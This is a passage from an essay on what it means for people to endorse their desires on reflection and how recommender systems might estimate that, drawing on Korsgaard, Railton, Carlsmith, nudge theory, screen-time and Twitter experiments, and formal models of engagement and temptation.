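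Brown doesn't say how to weigh the two aims against each other, and a recommender has to choose between them in Carmen's case. She has no second-order desire about gossip, so alignment gives no reason to interrupt her. Self-understanding does give a reason to tell her "You watch about an hour of celebrity news a night. Would you like more of it?" Answering may well lead her to form a view, which may differ from the one she would have formed if the message had said "seven hours a week".

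## What has to happen for someone to endorse a desire on reflection?

Carmen might approve of her habit when a message describes it as an hour a night but disapprove when it says seven hours a week. So what she would endorse on reflection has no single answer until someone specifies the *reflection procedure*, including what she knows, how long she thinks and who helps her. Some philosophers would require only that she think honestly about where the desire comes from. Others ask what she would endorse if she knew everything relevant, which nobody can find out by asking her.

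### Turning approval on itself

Christine Korsgaard developed the best-known account of reflective endorsement to explain morality, not taste. In *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992), lectures she expanded into a book in 1996, she asked what gives moral demands authority over people who would rather do something else.

Korsgaard finds one answer in David Hume. Hume held that moral judgements come from feelings of approval and disapproval, so people can't check them against moral facts, but they can look at where the feelings come from and see whether they still approve. On her reading, Hume tested human faculties this way one at a time. The understanding fails because the more people question whether their reasoning leads to the truth, the less they believe its results. The moral sense passes because people who trace it back to sympathy find that they approve of sympathy too. Hume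 later brought in other points of view and argued that moral feelings also make a person happier.

A taste for gossip can pass the same test. Suppose Boris thinks about why he watches and finds that he likes hearing how other people's lives turn out. He is glad to be like that, and he doesn't lose sleep or friends by spending the hour this way, so he endorses the desire from every point of view he has. Ana's desire fails the test as soon as she considers it alongside the rest of her evening.

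Passing means only that the person finds no objection from any of their own points of view. Korsgaard thinks Hume took the idea from Francis Hutcheson, who had to answer the charge that a moral sense's approval of itself is trivial. Hutcheson replied that people can also judge the moral sense from self-interest or from concern for others, but that they have no standpoint outside all of these. So Boris's verdict can't show that gossip is worthwhile by some further measure, or that he would still approve of it if he acquired a new interest that competed for the hour.

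A second limit is that someone can endorse a desire in general without endorsing it in a particular case. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer who finds a dead client's later will, which leaves the money to a worthless nephew instead of medical research. The lawyer would disapprove of herself if she suppressed the will, but she has read Hume and knows that her disapproval responds to the usual effects of unjust acts, whereas this one would do only good. She endorses her dislike of injustice in general, but not in this case. Similarly, Boris may approve of gossip as a way to relax without approving of the clip that keeps him up at one in the morning.

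Korsgaard, following Kant, concludes that people have to test each impulse by reflecting on it as it arises. Having a reason to act on a desire means having reflected on it successfully. But the person needs some basis for the verdict, which raises the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Her answer is *practical identity*, a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. Most people have a jumble of these identities. Ana is a sister who trades celebrity news on the phone, and she is also someone who has to be up at six. Her verdict on a desire may depend on which of these identities a question addresses.

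In a footnote, Korsgaard denies that a reflective person can be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. She argues that people who act on whatever they want at the moment are treating that want as a reason, which commits them to a principle. If she is right, Carmen has a second-order volition after all. Carmen's viewing log still wouldn't show what she endorses, because pausing on a flashy clip is hardly adopting a principle.

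### Writing the target down

An engineer who wants to estimate endorsement needs a target with no missing parts. One way to write it is as a function that gives the verdict of user *u* on desire *d* after reflection procedure *r*:

$$
E(u, d, r) \in \{\text{endorses},\ \text{disowns},\ \text{no verdict}\}
$$

The earlier example added *w* · Pr(the user would endorse watching this) to the ranking formula. This term specifies a user and a desire but no procedure for reflection, so two teams could train models on it in good faith and produce different feeds. Korsgaard's lawyer example shows that the desire, *d*, must also be described carefully, because the same person may judge "watching gossip", "watching gossip every night" and "watching this clip now" differently.

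The procedure leaves more open. Ana could reflect with what she already knows, with her viewing totals in front of her, or after reading about screens and sleep. Someone has to select that reading, just as the organisers of deliberative polls select the briefing citizens receive before giving an opinion. She could take a minute or a week, and she could be calm or tired. Watson preferred a cool moment, but in *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks why a cool moment should count for more than a hot one when no independent truth about value exists for cool reflection to track.

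She could also think it over alone, with her sister or with a chatbot. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a proposal for AI systems that would model people's preferences about their own preferences, considers relying on what a person would have endorsed "if asked". It warns that the system could then influence the answer by choosing the questions.

The same proposal raises the question of how many levels reflection should cover. Its provisional rule is that higher-order preferences override lower ones. Suppose someone wants their choice between two things never to depend on what else is available. They then take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, a choice that depends on the largest slice being there. On reflection, they side with the choice over their second-order preference. A procedure that stopped at the second order would have wrongly overridden the choice.

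Finally, a person may reach different verdicts each time they reflect, and the ranking can then depend on how the platform combines those verdicts. Suppose Ana considers her gossip habit on ten occasions over a month, endorsing it four times and disowning it six times, while she endorses her interest in woodworking nine times out of ten. In the earlier example, the ordinary pipeline scored the gossip clip at 2.56 and the woodworking clip at 1.79. If the platform adds the share of favourable verdicts with a weight of 1, the gossip clip ranks first by 2.96 to 2.69. If it instead adds 1 when most verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise, the woodworking clip ranks first by 2.79 to 2.56.

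A predicted probability of 0.4 is also ambiguous, because Ana may waver or she may have a firm view that the model can't predict with certainty. Asking her once would settle the question only if she has a firm view.

Much confusion comes from using "endorse on reflection" to mean three different things. *Actual endorsement* is a verdict the person has already reached. *Endorsement if asked today* is what they would say after a procedure that is feasible now. *Endorsement under ideal conditions* is what they would say after an idealised procedure that nobody could carry out. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) draws a similar distinction between the preferences people happen to have, the *informed* preferences they can form with accurate information and careful judgement, and the *ideal* preferences they would have with complete information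 and unlimited cognitive abilities.

Ana's present wish may differ from her idealised one, and she might give a third answer if asked tonight, after a bad day. Carmen has no actual verdict. A platform can look up an actual verdict if the user has recorded it, and it can test a forecast of what people would say today by asking a sample of them. It has no way to test a forecast of what they would say under ideal conditions.

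### Advisers who know everything

Peter Railton defended an appeal to ideal conditions in 1986. He proposed that something is good for a person if a fully informed and perfectly rational version of that person, considering the person's actual situation, would want them to want it. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. The idealized Lonnie, "Lonnie-Plus", knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus need not be thirsty himself, because he is advising Lonnie. Fumagalli notes that even Sobel, a leading critic of such theories, thinks treating the ideal self as an adviser avoids confusing the interests of the two selves.

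David Lewis's 1989 version places more weight on imagination. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. On Lewis's view, Ana should picture her evenings with and without gossip as vividly as she can, and then see whether she wants to want gossip.

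Lonnie's case is persuasive because he has a settled aim, feeling better, and is wrong about how to achieve it. Carlsmith suspects that much of idealisation's appeal comes from mistakes of this kind. He lists eight people whom it seems to help, but only one has made such a mistake, a man who cares about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unfeeling robot. The others include a woman whose passion for a cause comes from wanting to impress a friend, and another who takes a sadistic pleasure in a colleague's failures and wishes she didn't. Their advisers, like Ana's, have to decide which parts of them should prevail.

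In 1994 David Sobel questioned whether anyone could be informed in the required sense. The adviser has to know what each possible life is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Sobel's example is life in a traditional Amish community, which would feel different to someone who remembered all the alternatives. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before beginning the next and recovers all the memories at the end, there is no reason to trust the preferences of someone holding so many memories at once. She might even find Ana's actual life so limited that it hardly seemed worth continuing. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in a feed, where an adviser who had watched every gossip clip ever made would be a poor judge of how much someone who watches three a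 week enjoys one.

Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why Ana should listen to this adviser. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Acquiring all that information would change Ana's character, and she may not accept the person she would become as an authority over her. Whether she accepts the change depends partly on what kind of person she wants to be, which is close to what she hoped the adviser would tell her.

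The same facts can produce different desires. In a 1988 paper on a related theory by Richard Brandt, David Velleman pointed out that facts have to reach a person in some form, such as words, numbers or pictures, and that the form affects how much they move that person. Ana's habit could be described as taking up an hour a night or fifteen days a year, or shown in a film of her sitting alone on the sofa, and all three would be equally accurate. The "fully and vividly informed" standard doesn't specify which of these she should have in mind when she decides.

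Carlsmith imagines an extreme case, "galaxy Joe", a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something he can't explain to the original Joe, and says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The original Joe can't tell whether his successor has understood something precious or gone wrong. On the theory Carlsmith is examining, the idealised self's attitudes are what make things valuable, so he sees no fact that would settle the question.

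Carlsmith's more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If the reflection procedure includes reading the novel, her idealised values are egoistic, and afterwards she will think that the book opened her eyes. Letting the idealised self choose the procedure doesn't help. Carlsmith argues that self-ratification is too easy to achieve, since a brainwashed person may also endorse the brainwashing. Letting the present self choose has its own problems, because Ana may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about gossip, and her views about reflection could not be corrected.

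### How far the replies reach

Rosati objected that full information accounts identify people with their current motivations and so leave no proper room for the question of who to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals belong to a person's motivational system. Ana's wish to be someone who reads in the evenings would then go into the idealisation along with her taste for gossip, but this doesn't determine how much weight her ideals should get.

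Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that most reasonable procedures may converge, so that the order in which a person reads the books hardly matters. The second is that, if they don't converge, perhaps people should tolerate some vagueness, as they do with baldness. His possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but few of them would want him to devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. This reply works well for eating bricks but helps less with an hour of gossip, because well-informed versions of Ana could easily differ about it.

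He concludes that the idealised selves are advisers rather than authorities. Someone who learns what they would think under various conditions still has to choose how to respond. Ana could consider the prediction that she would drop gossip after a month of reflection and reasonably say "maybe so, but not this year". A recommender that had already removed the clips would have treated the prediction as binding.

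A commenter on the essay suggests taking small steps, where the person at each step would approve of the next. Ana might first agree to look at her totals, then decide whether to talk them over with someone. The commenter concedes that even simple steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

### Better off, as judged by whom?

Economists met the same problem when they tried to justify *nudges*, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts fruit at the front of the counter and cake at the back. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test, in *Nudge* (2008), is whether the change makes people better off "as judged by themselves", which suggests deferring to actual customers. Their 2003 article had instead described the relevant preferences as the ones people would have with complete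 information and unlimited cognitive abilities, which real customers lack.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this presumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser inside a fallible psychological shell. They imagine a customer who takes whichever dessert is at the front, then suppose he has unlimited powers of reasoning. He may still want cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. He has made no error, so correcting errors would not reveal a stable preference.

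A feed orders items differently for each user. If Ana wants gossip when gossip comes first and woodworking when woodworking comes first, a designer who promises to show her "what she really prefers" may be looking for a preference that doesn't exist. Fumagalli poses a dilemma about such "purified" preferences. If they are real attitudes, there is little psychological evidence that people have them. If they are hypothetical, it isn't clear why they should matter to the person's welfare.

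In a 2018 reply, Sunstein distinguished three kinds of case. In the first, people have clear preferences beforehand, and the nudge helps them get what they want, as a GPS does. In the second, people have a self-control problem and would welcome help. In the third, people would be content with either result, or the nudge itself creates the preference, so the designer can't rely on their judgement to decide what to do. Boris, Ana and Carmen fit these categories closely, in that order. The reply shows that deferring to people's judgement doesn't always require an inner agent, but Sunstein also concedes that this standard can't settle cases like Carmen's.

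Fumagalli answers that we can ask whether a preference rests on accurate information and fits with the person's other preferences without positing an inner agent. He relies on a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which one option is *unambiguously* better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices between two options change with the setting, the method doesn't rank them unless someone can show that the person misunderstood the options. For example, Ana might choose a call from her sister over gossip in every setting, while her choice between gossip and woodworking depends on the order of the options. The recommender could then rank the call above gossip but would have no basis for ranking gossip against woodworking.

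The method is cautious, and Fumagalli reports Bernheim's concession that it may not discriminate well where inconsistent choices are pervasive. Fumagalli thinks they seldom are, and adds that the method can still give a range where it can't give a single answer. But he has ordinary economic choices in mind. In a feed, where position strongly affects what people watch, the method may leave many cases undecided.

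Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, apply this literature directly to recommenders. The usual justification for recommenders is that they make users better off by estimating and supplying what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. A platform therefore can't assume that its data are about the preferences that matter for welfare. Ordinary practice supports their argument. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction.

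Switching from clicks to endorsement only partly answers this criticism. Fumagalli quotes the philosopher Daniel Hausman's point that finding out what people would prefer if they were informed is different from finding out what is good for them. Ana could endorse a habit on full reflection and still be worse off for it. A designer could drop the claim about welfare and say that the recommender should follow Ana's verdict because it is her evening. This more modest justification depends heavily on the verdict really being Ana's.

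### What Ana can check

That dependence suggests an argument against idealisation. To estimate a verdict, somebody has to specify the procedure and predict its outcome. The further the procedure departs from anything Ana could do, the less her reactions can correct the prediction, and the more the result reflects the choices of whoever built the model.

| Procedure | What the modeller supplies | What Ana can check |
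|---|---|---|
| She sees last month's total and says what she thinks | The wording and the figure | The verdict, which she gives herself |
| She goes a week without gossip and then decides | The length of the trial and what fills the gap | The verdict, if she sits through the week |
| A model predicts her view after she has read the research on screens and sleep | The choice of research and a forecast of her reaction | The research, and her reaction to a summary |
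| A model predicts what a fully informed, flawlessly rational Ana would want for her | The adviser's character, how she learned everything, and how she settles conflicts | Only whether the advice appeals to her |

A model learns to predict verdicts from examples of verdicts. For the first two procedures, the examples can come from users. No one has collected a verdict from a fully informed person, so for the last procedure the examples have to come from paid annotators or another language model. Their verdicts on gossip then become the standard of accuracy, and a model that reproduces them perfectly will appear to predict what Ana would want.

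In the wider debate about AI, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train AI systems to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful even when users prefer otherwise. They describe this minimum as "what humans aspire to when reflecting" on the AI they would want to encounter. Kazeev and Phan chose the four items themselves, and defend the choice by saying that developers can measure each one against something external, such as forecasting scores for accuracy. That is a fair defence of accuracy, but there is no such measure of whether an hour of gossip is worth Ana's time.

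That argument is too simple, though. Idealisation makes checking harder mainly when it changes how the person weighs things, rather than giving them information they can use. Lonnie-Plus is as idealised as an adviser can be, yet Lonnie can check his advice by drinking some water and seeing how he feels. A very modest procedure can also give the modeller a great deal of power. Someone can answer "Do you really want to waste another evening?" in five seconds, but their answer mostly reflects the effect of the word "waste".

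Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, offers a way to draw that line. He argues that a fully informed self can't reasonably want Ana to want something unless there is a rational way for her to come to want it, so the adviser's recommendations are limited to what the adviser could reliably convey to her. This suggests that if a recommender predicts Ana would give up gossip once she knew how it affected her sleep, it should be able to tell her about the effect and leave the decision to her. If it can't explain its reasons in terms she could follow, it shouldn't act on them. Carmen's two messages show that even this isn't enough, because a true statement can persuade by its wording.

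### Answers that survive many small tests

A designer could also give up looking for the one right procedure and use many modest ones. Ana could consider gossip on a Sunday morning and after a long day, with the nightly figure and with the yearly one, alone and with her sister. Call this set of procedures *R*. Her endorsement is *stable* if she gives it every time:

$$
\text{Ana stably endorses } d \iff E(\text{Ana}, d, r) = \text{endorses for every } r \in R
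$$

Likewise, a person disowns a desire if she disowns it under every procedure in the set, and mixed results count as no verdict. This definition applies Bernheim and Rangel's idea to reflection instead of choice. Ana can carry out every procedure herself, so she can check every part of the result, and no single wording or mood decides it. If she disowns her taste under all of them, the modeller who picked the procedures has had much less influence on the result than one who invented an all-knowing adviser.

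This weakens the argument against idealisation, because a recommender can discount what Ana happens to say tonight without appealing to anyone but Ana. But checking for stability only removes the effects of things that vary between the runs. The man with the robot puppy would love it both on Sunday morning and after a long day. Dina's shame about romance novels could survive any number of calm conversations if none of them touched on the teacher who mocked her. To catch such cases, somebody has to suspect that a particular fact or piece of history matters, and *R* has to include a run in which the person learns or recalls it.

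The modeller also decides how many runs must agree. Requiring all of them to agree would leave many people with no verdict. Carmen, who says yes to an hour a night and no to seven hours a week, would get none, so the engagement terms in the formula would determine what her feed shows. Requiring eight runs out of ten to agree would produce more verdicts, but a different set of ten would have reversed some of them.

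The temptation to simulate the runs is a more serious threat. A language model can play Boris on a Sunday, Boris after work and Boris with his sister in a few seconds. If its training has led it to assume that nobody would endorse gossip on reflection, all ten simulated versions of Boris will reject it, and the result will look stable even though every answer comes from the same assumption. Only runs with the real Boris could expose this, but he might put up with just one or two such conversations a month, whereas the platform has a record of what he watched every night.

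## Can what people endorse be recovered from what they do?

A platform that can talk to Boris only once or twice a month has an obvious reason to try to infer what he endorses from his viewing record. The record is enormous, costs almost nothing to collect, and doesn't depend on how a question is worded.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that observers can't infer a person's preferences from that person's actions alone. Brown, who applies the argument to recommenders, gives the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette. An onlooker can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen proposed using "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion".

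Brown's twelve seconds of video had six possible explanations, from enjoyment to an interruption by a spouse. A longer record would rule out some of them, because a spouse wouldn't interrupt the same kind of video every night. But it wouldn't distinguish Ana from Boris, whose records could stay identical for years. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations and more evidence of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

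This would matter little in practice if people mostly endorsed what they did. Two experiments measured how far they don't.

### People who pay to be stopped

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

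A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. A limit took effect the next day and blocked the app once the time ran out. The feature was optional and nobody was paid to use it, but 89% of the group did so. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 minutes a day less on social media than the control group, a reduction of about 16%. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests that they wanted help limiting their use.

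In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. Over three weeks, use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If cutting down now makes it easier to use less later, some of tonight's viewing is a result of last month's. A recommender that treats Ana's long record of gossip as proof of a strong preference is partly measuring a habit that its own earlier recommendations helped to form.

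Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate varied widely, from under ten minutes for 22% of participants to over 100 for 13%. A recommender that discounted everyone's viewing by a third would discount too much for people like Boris and might discount too little for people like Ana.

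The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and short videos were less common than they are now. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal use, and the researchers think the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. The limits had no statistically significant effect on well-being, so the experiment is better evidence that people's behavior differs from their plans than that it differs from what makes them happy.

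The experiment offers some hope for learning endorsement from behaviour, because people given the right tool act on their second-order preferences as well as their first-order ones. But Ana sets a limit on Sunday and tries to open more clips on Monday, and an observer has to decide which action represents her. Allcott and colleagues favour the limit, because they define overuse by what people would choose for themselves in advance. That is reasonable for most participants, but less so for someone who sets limits only after a guilt-inducing call from her mother.

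The absence of a limit is harder to interpret. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the original report of the experiment, found that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. So the lack of a limit on Carmen's phone isn't evidence that she endorses her nightly hour.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

Screen limits concern how long people spend on an app, but a recommender also needs to know what they want to see there. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this on Twitter, now X, in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said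 whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, however, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so for politics, what participants said they preferred conflicted with time spent.

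Behaviour is therefore some evidence of what people endorse. Judged by users' own standards, a ranking built from it did about as well as a list of recent posts, and it failed on a particular kind of content. Behaviour is probably a good guide to what people want from posts on topics like gardening, but a bad one for posts that make them furious.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on stated preferences, re-ordering each participant's twenty or so tweets by whether they said they wanted to see them and keeping the top ten. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer attacked the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulation may have had few civil posts by opponents to choose from, since it had only about twenty tweets per person. Still, this is a reason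 not to treat a stated preference as a reflective one. The question "Do you want to see tweets like this?" is about a first-order desire, and someone who enjoys an insult can answer yes without approving of their appetite for insults.

Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a more recent study that started from people's values rather than their opinions of individual posts. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts into the "For You" feed if they conflicted with a user's values than if they matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with. General values are only a rough guide to what someone wants to read, since a person who values humility may still enjoy a boastful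 footballer's posts, but they are less likely than ratings of individual posts to depend on the person's mood at the time.

Better prediction of behaviour may widen the gap between what people do and what they endorse. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less between people, which makes them easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour accurately will therefore learn mostly about these reactions. Lerman asks researchers to measure behaviour, preference and value separately, since a platform that records only behaviour can't detect when preference and value diverge.

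### Longer sessions, for better or worse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the host means well, to show how a platform can harm users by treating consumption as proof of preference, even if it doesn't put profit first.

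They model the user as two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive. If the current item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. *System 2* looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app and, whenever system 1 has lost interest, whether to stay.

Four quantities determine what happens. Let *b* be the average benefit of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts, and *W* the benefit of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. Each item hooks system 1 with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. If the user opens the app, then on average:

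$$
\text{items watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}
\qquad\qquad
\text{net benefit} = \frac{b-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}
$$

The user watches the 1/(1 − *q*) items before system 2 wants to stop, and the *p*/(1 − *p*) items afterwards, while system 1 keeps the session going. These later items bring system 2 no benefit, and each takes up time worth *W* to the user.

A hypothetical app with *b* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0 has an average session of five items and a net benefit of 5. If one team of engineers finds more interesting videos, raising *q* to 0.875, sessions grow to eight items and the benefit rises to 8. If another team instead edits every video to end on a cliffhanger, raising *p* to 0.75, sessions also grow to eight items but the benefit falls to 2. A company that measures only session length would rate the two changes equally.

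Suppose the cliffhanger team keeps raising *p*. When *p* reaches 5/6, sessions average ten items and the net benefit to the user is zero. Any further increase makes the net benefit negative, and system 2, anticipating this, stops opening the app. Until then, the company's figures improve steadily. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

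Quitting is also behaviour, so a platform could learn something from whether people return. But this evidence comes late and concerns the whole app, not the clips that drove the user away. People may also return partly out of habit, as the screen-time experiment suggests. A platform cannot simply penalise moreish items either, because they are sometimes the ones system 2 values most.

The model gives a platform a reason to distrust session length, but Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate, rather than show, that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. The model therefore can't represent someone who sides with their impulsive self, as Boris might on a Friday.

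Engagement can mislead even when the user has no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the option they like best. Most people mildly enjoy popular items, and a few would love niche ones. Engagement counts every choice equally, whether the user liked the item or adored it, so when the enthusiasts are rare, a platform that maximises engagement shows only popular items and never identifies them. For a platform that plans well ahead, mixing in niche items early on lowers engagement by about 0.12% and raises users' benefit by about 53%. More varied recommendations would fix this problem without anyone asking users a question, but they wouldn't fix Ana's, because her behaviour would still reflect both what she values and what she can't resist.

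### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to separate the two by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In their model, each item has two scores for each user. *Enrichment*, *u*, is the value the user gets from consuming it. *Temptation*, *v*, is its immediate appeal. The user picks whichever available option has the highest choice score, and their rating depends on a separate feedback score:

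$$
\text{choice} = \lambda_C\,u + (1-\lambda_C)\,v
\qquad\qquad
\text{rating} = \lambda_F\,u + (1-\lambda_F)\,v
$$

The weight λC measures how much enrichment counts when a person chooses something, and λF measures how much it counts when they rate it. Both lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that λF is larger than λC for everyone, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

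The available options include whatever the person could be doing elsewhere. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where the film was no more tempting but there were fewer alternatives.

Suppose Ana opens a video site with λC = 0.3 and λF = 0.8. If nothing on the page attracts her, she will play a game on her phone. All the numbers are invented.

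| Option | Enrichment *u* | Temptation *v* | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Interview programme | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gossip clip | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Phone game (outside option) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The documentary's choice score, for example, is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. A site that follows ratings would recommend the documentary, but Ana would choose the game instead, because it scores 0.52, and get an enrichment of 0.1. A site that follows clicks would recommend the gossip clip, which she would watch for an enrichment of 0.2. The best recommendation is the interview programme. It is less enriching than the documentary, but its choice score of 0.60 is higher than the game's, so she would watch it and get an enrichment of 0.6.

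Adding the gossip clip beside the interview would bring her back down to 0.2, because she would pick the clip. An extra option can therefore do a lot of harm here, whereas in most theories of choice it does none because people can ignore it. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows everything except which outside option will be available should show only the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. They add that the model suits sites such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds, where seeing an item and consuming it are nearly the same.

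In simulations, this method gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks or ratings alone. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the results are evidence that the method works if real people behave that way too.

### The same scores with the opposite verdict

Now exchange enrichment and temptation for every option, and change the weights to λC = 0.7 and λF = 0.2.

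| Option | Enrichment *u* | Temptation *v* | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Interview programme | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gossip clip | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Phone game (outside option) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The documentary's choice score is now 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, which is still 0.41. Every other score is also unchanged, so Ana makes the same choices and gives the same ratings as before. But the gossip clip is now the most enriching option and the documentary is the least enriching, so the best recommendation is the gossip clip.

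The same ambiguity would arise with any set of options. Exchanging *u* and *v* while replacing each weight λ with 1 − λ only changes the order in which the formula adds its two terms, so every item keeps the same score. However many videos Ana rates, her ratings give the site no reason to prefer one table to the other.

Only the assumption that λF exceeds λC rules out the second table, where λF is 0.2 and λC is 0.7. This assumption is plausible for Ana, who watches gossip on impulse and marks it down when she thinks about it, but much less so for Dina, who hides her romance novels on the train. Suppose Dina gives romances two stars and prize-winners five because her colleagues can see her ratings, but still picks romances on tired evenings for reasons she would defend on reflection. Her choices then reflect what she values, while her ratings reflect the appeal of looking well read. The app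 would get this backwards, classifying romances as tempting and prize-winners as enriching.

The evidence in the paper can't show how common people like Dina are. In one set of simulations, Anwar and colleagues drew each user's weights so that the assumption held. In another, they used real ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site, but set λF to 1 for everybody, which means temptation never affects a rating. MovieLens had no record of which films people had chosen from which recommendations, so the researchers had to simulate those choices too.

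Even when the assumption is true, it determines only the direction in which to correct a rating. Solving the two equations for enrichment gives:

$$
u = \text{rating} + \frac{1-\lambda_F}{\lambda_F-\lambda_C}\,(\text{rating} - \text{choice})
$$

If λF is the larger weight, an item that scores higher in ratings than in choices has an enrichment above its rating, by an amount that depends on the exact weights. For example, a comedy scores 0.70 in both, and a history programme scores 0.40 in choices and 0.60 in ratings. If the weight is 0.3 for choices and 0.8 for ratings, their enrichment is 0.70 and 0.68, so the comedy is slightly better for the user. If λF is 0.65 instead, the history programme's enrichment is 0.80, and it is clearly better. Anwar and colleagues also assume that enrichment and temptation each depend on a few hidden features of users and items, which may narrow down the weights.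 Under that assumption, *u* and *v* can still be exchanged, because it treats both quantities in the same way.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The two tables illustrate a much more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. Together they produce the person's *policy* π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. An explanation of the policy is any pair that satisfies p(R) = π.

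Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, which is far more than any platform knows. Even then, their first theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. Ana's viewing is therefore compatible with her wanting gossip, wanting to be a beekeeper, or wanting nothing at all.

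Preferring the simplest of these explanations does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and by this measure some of the silliest explanations are among the simplest. Examples include the explanation that Ana always wants to do exactly what she does and succeeds, and the explanation that she always wants to do the opposite and fails.

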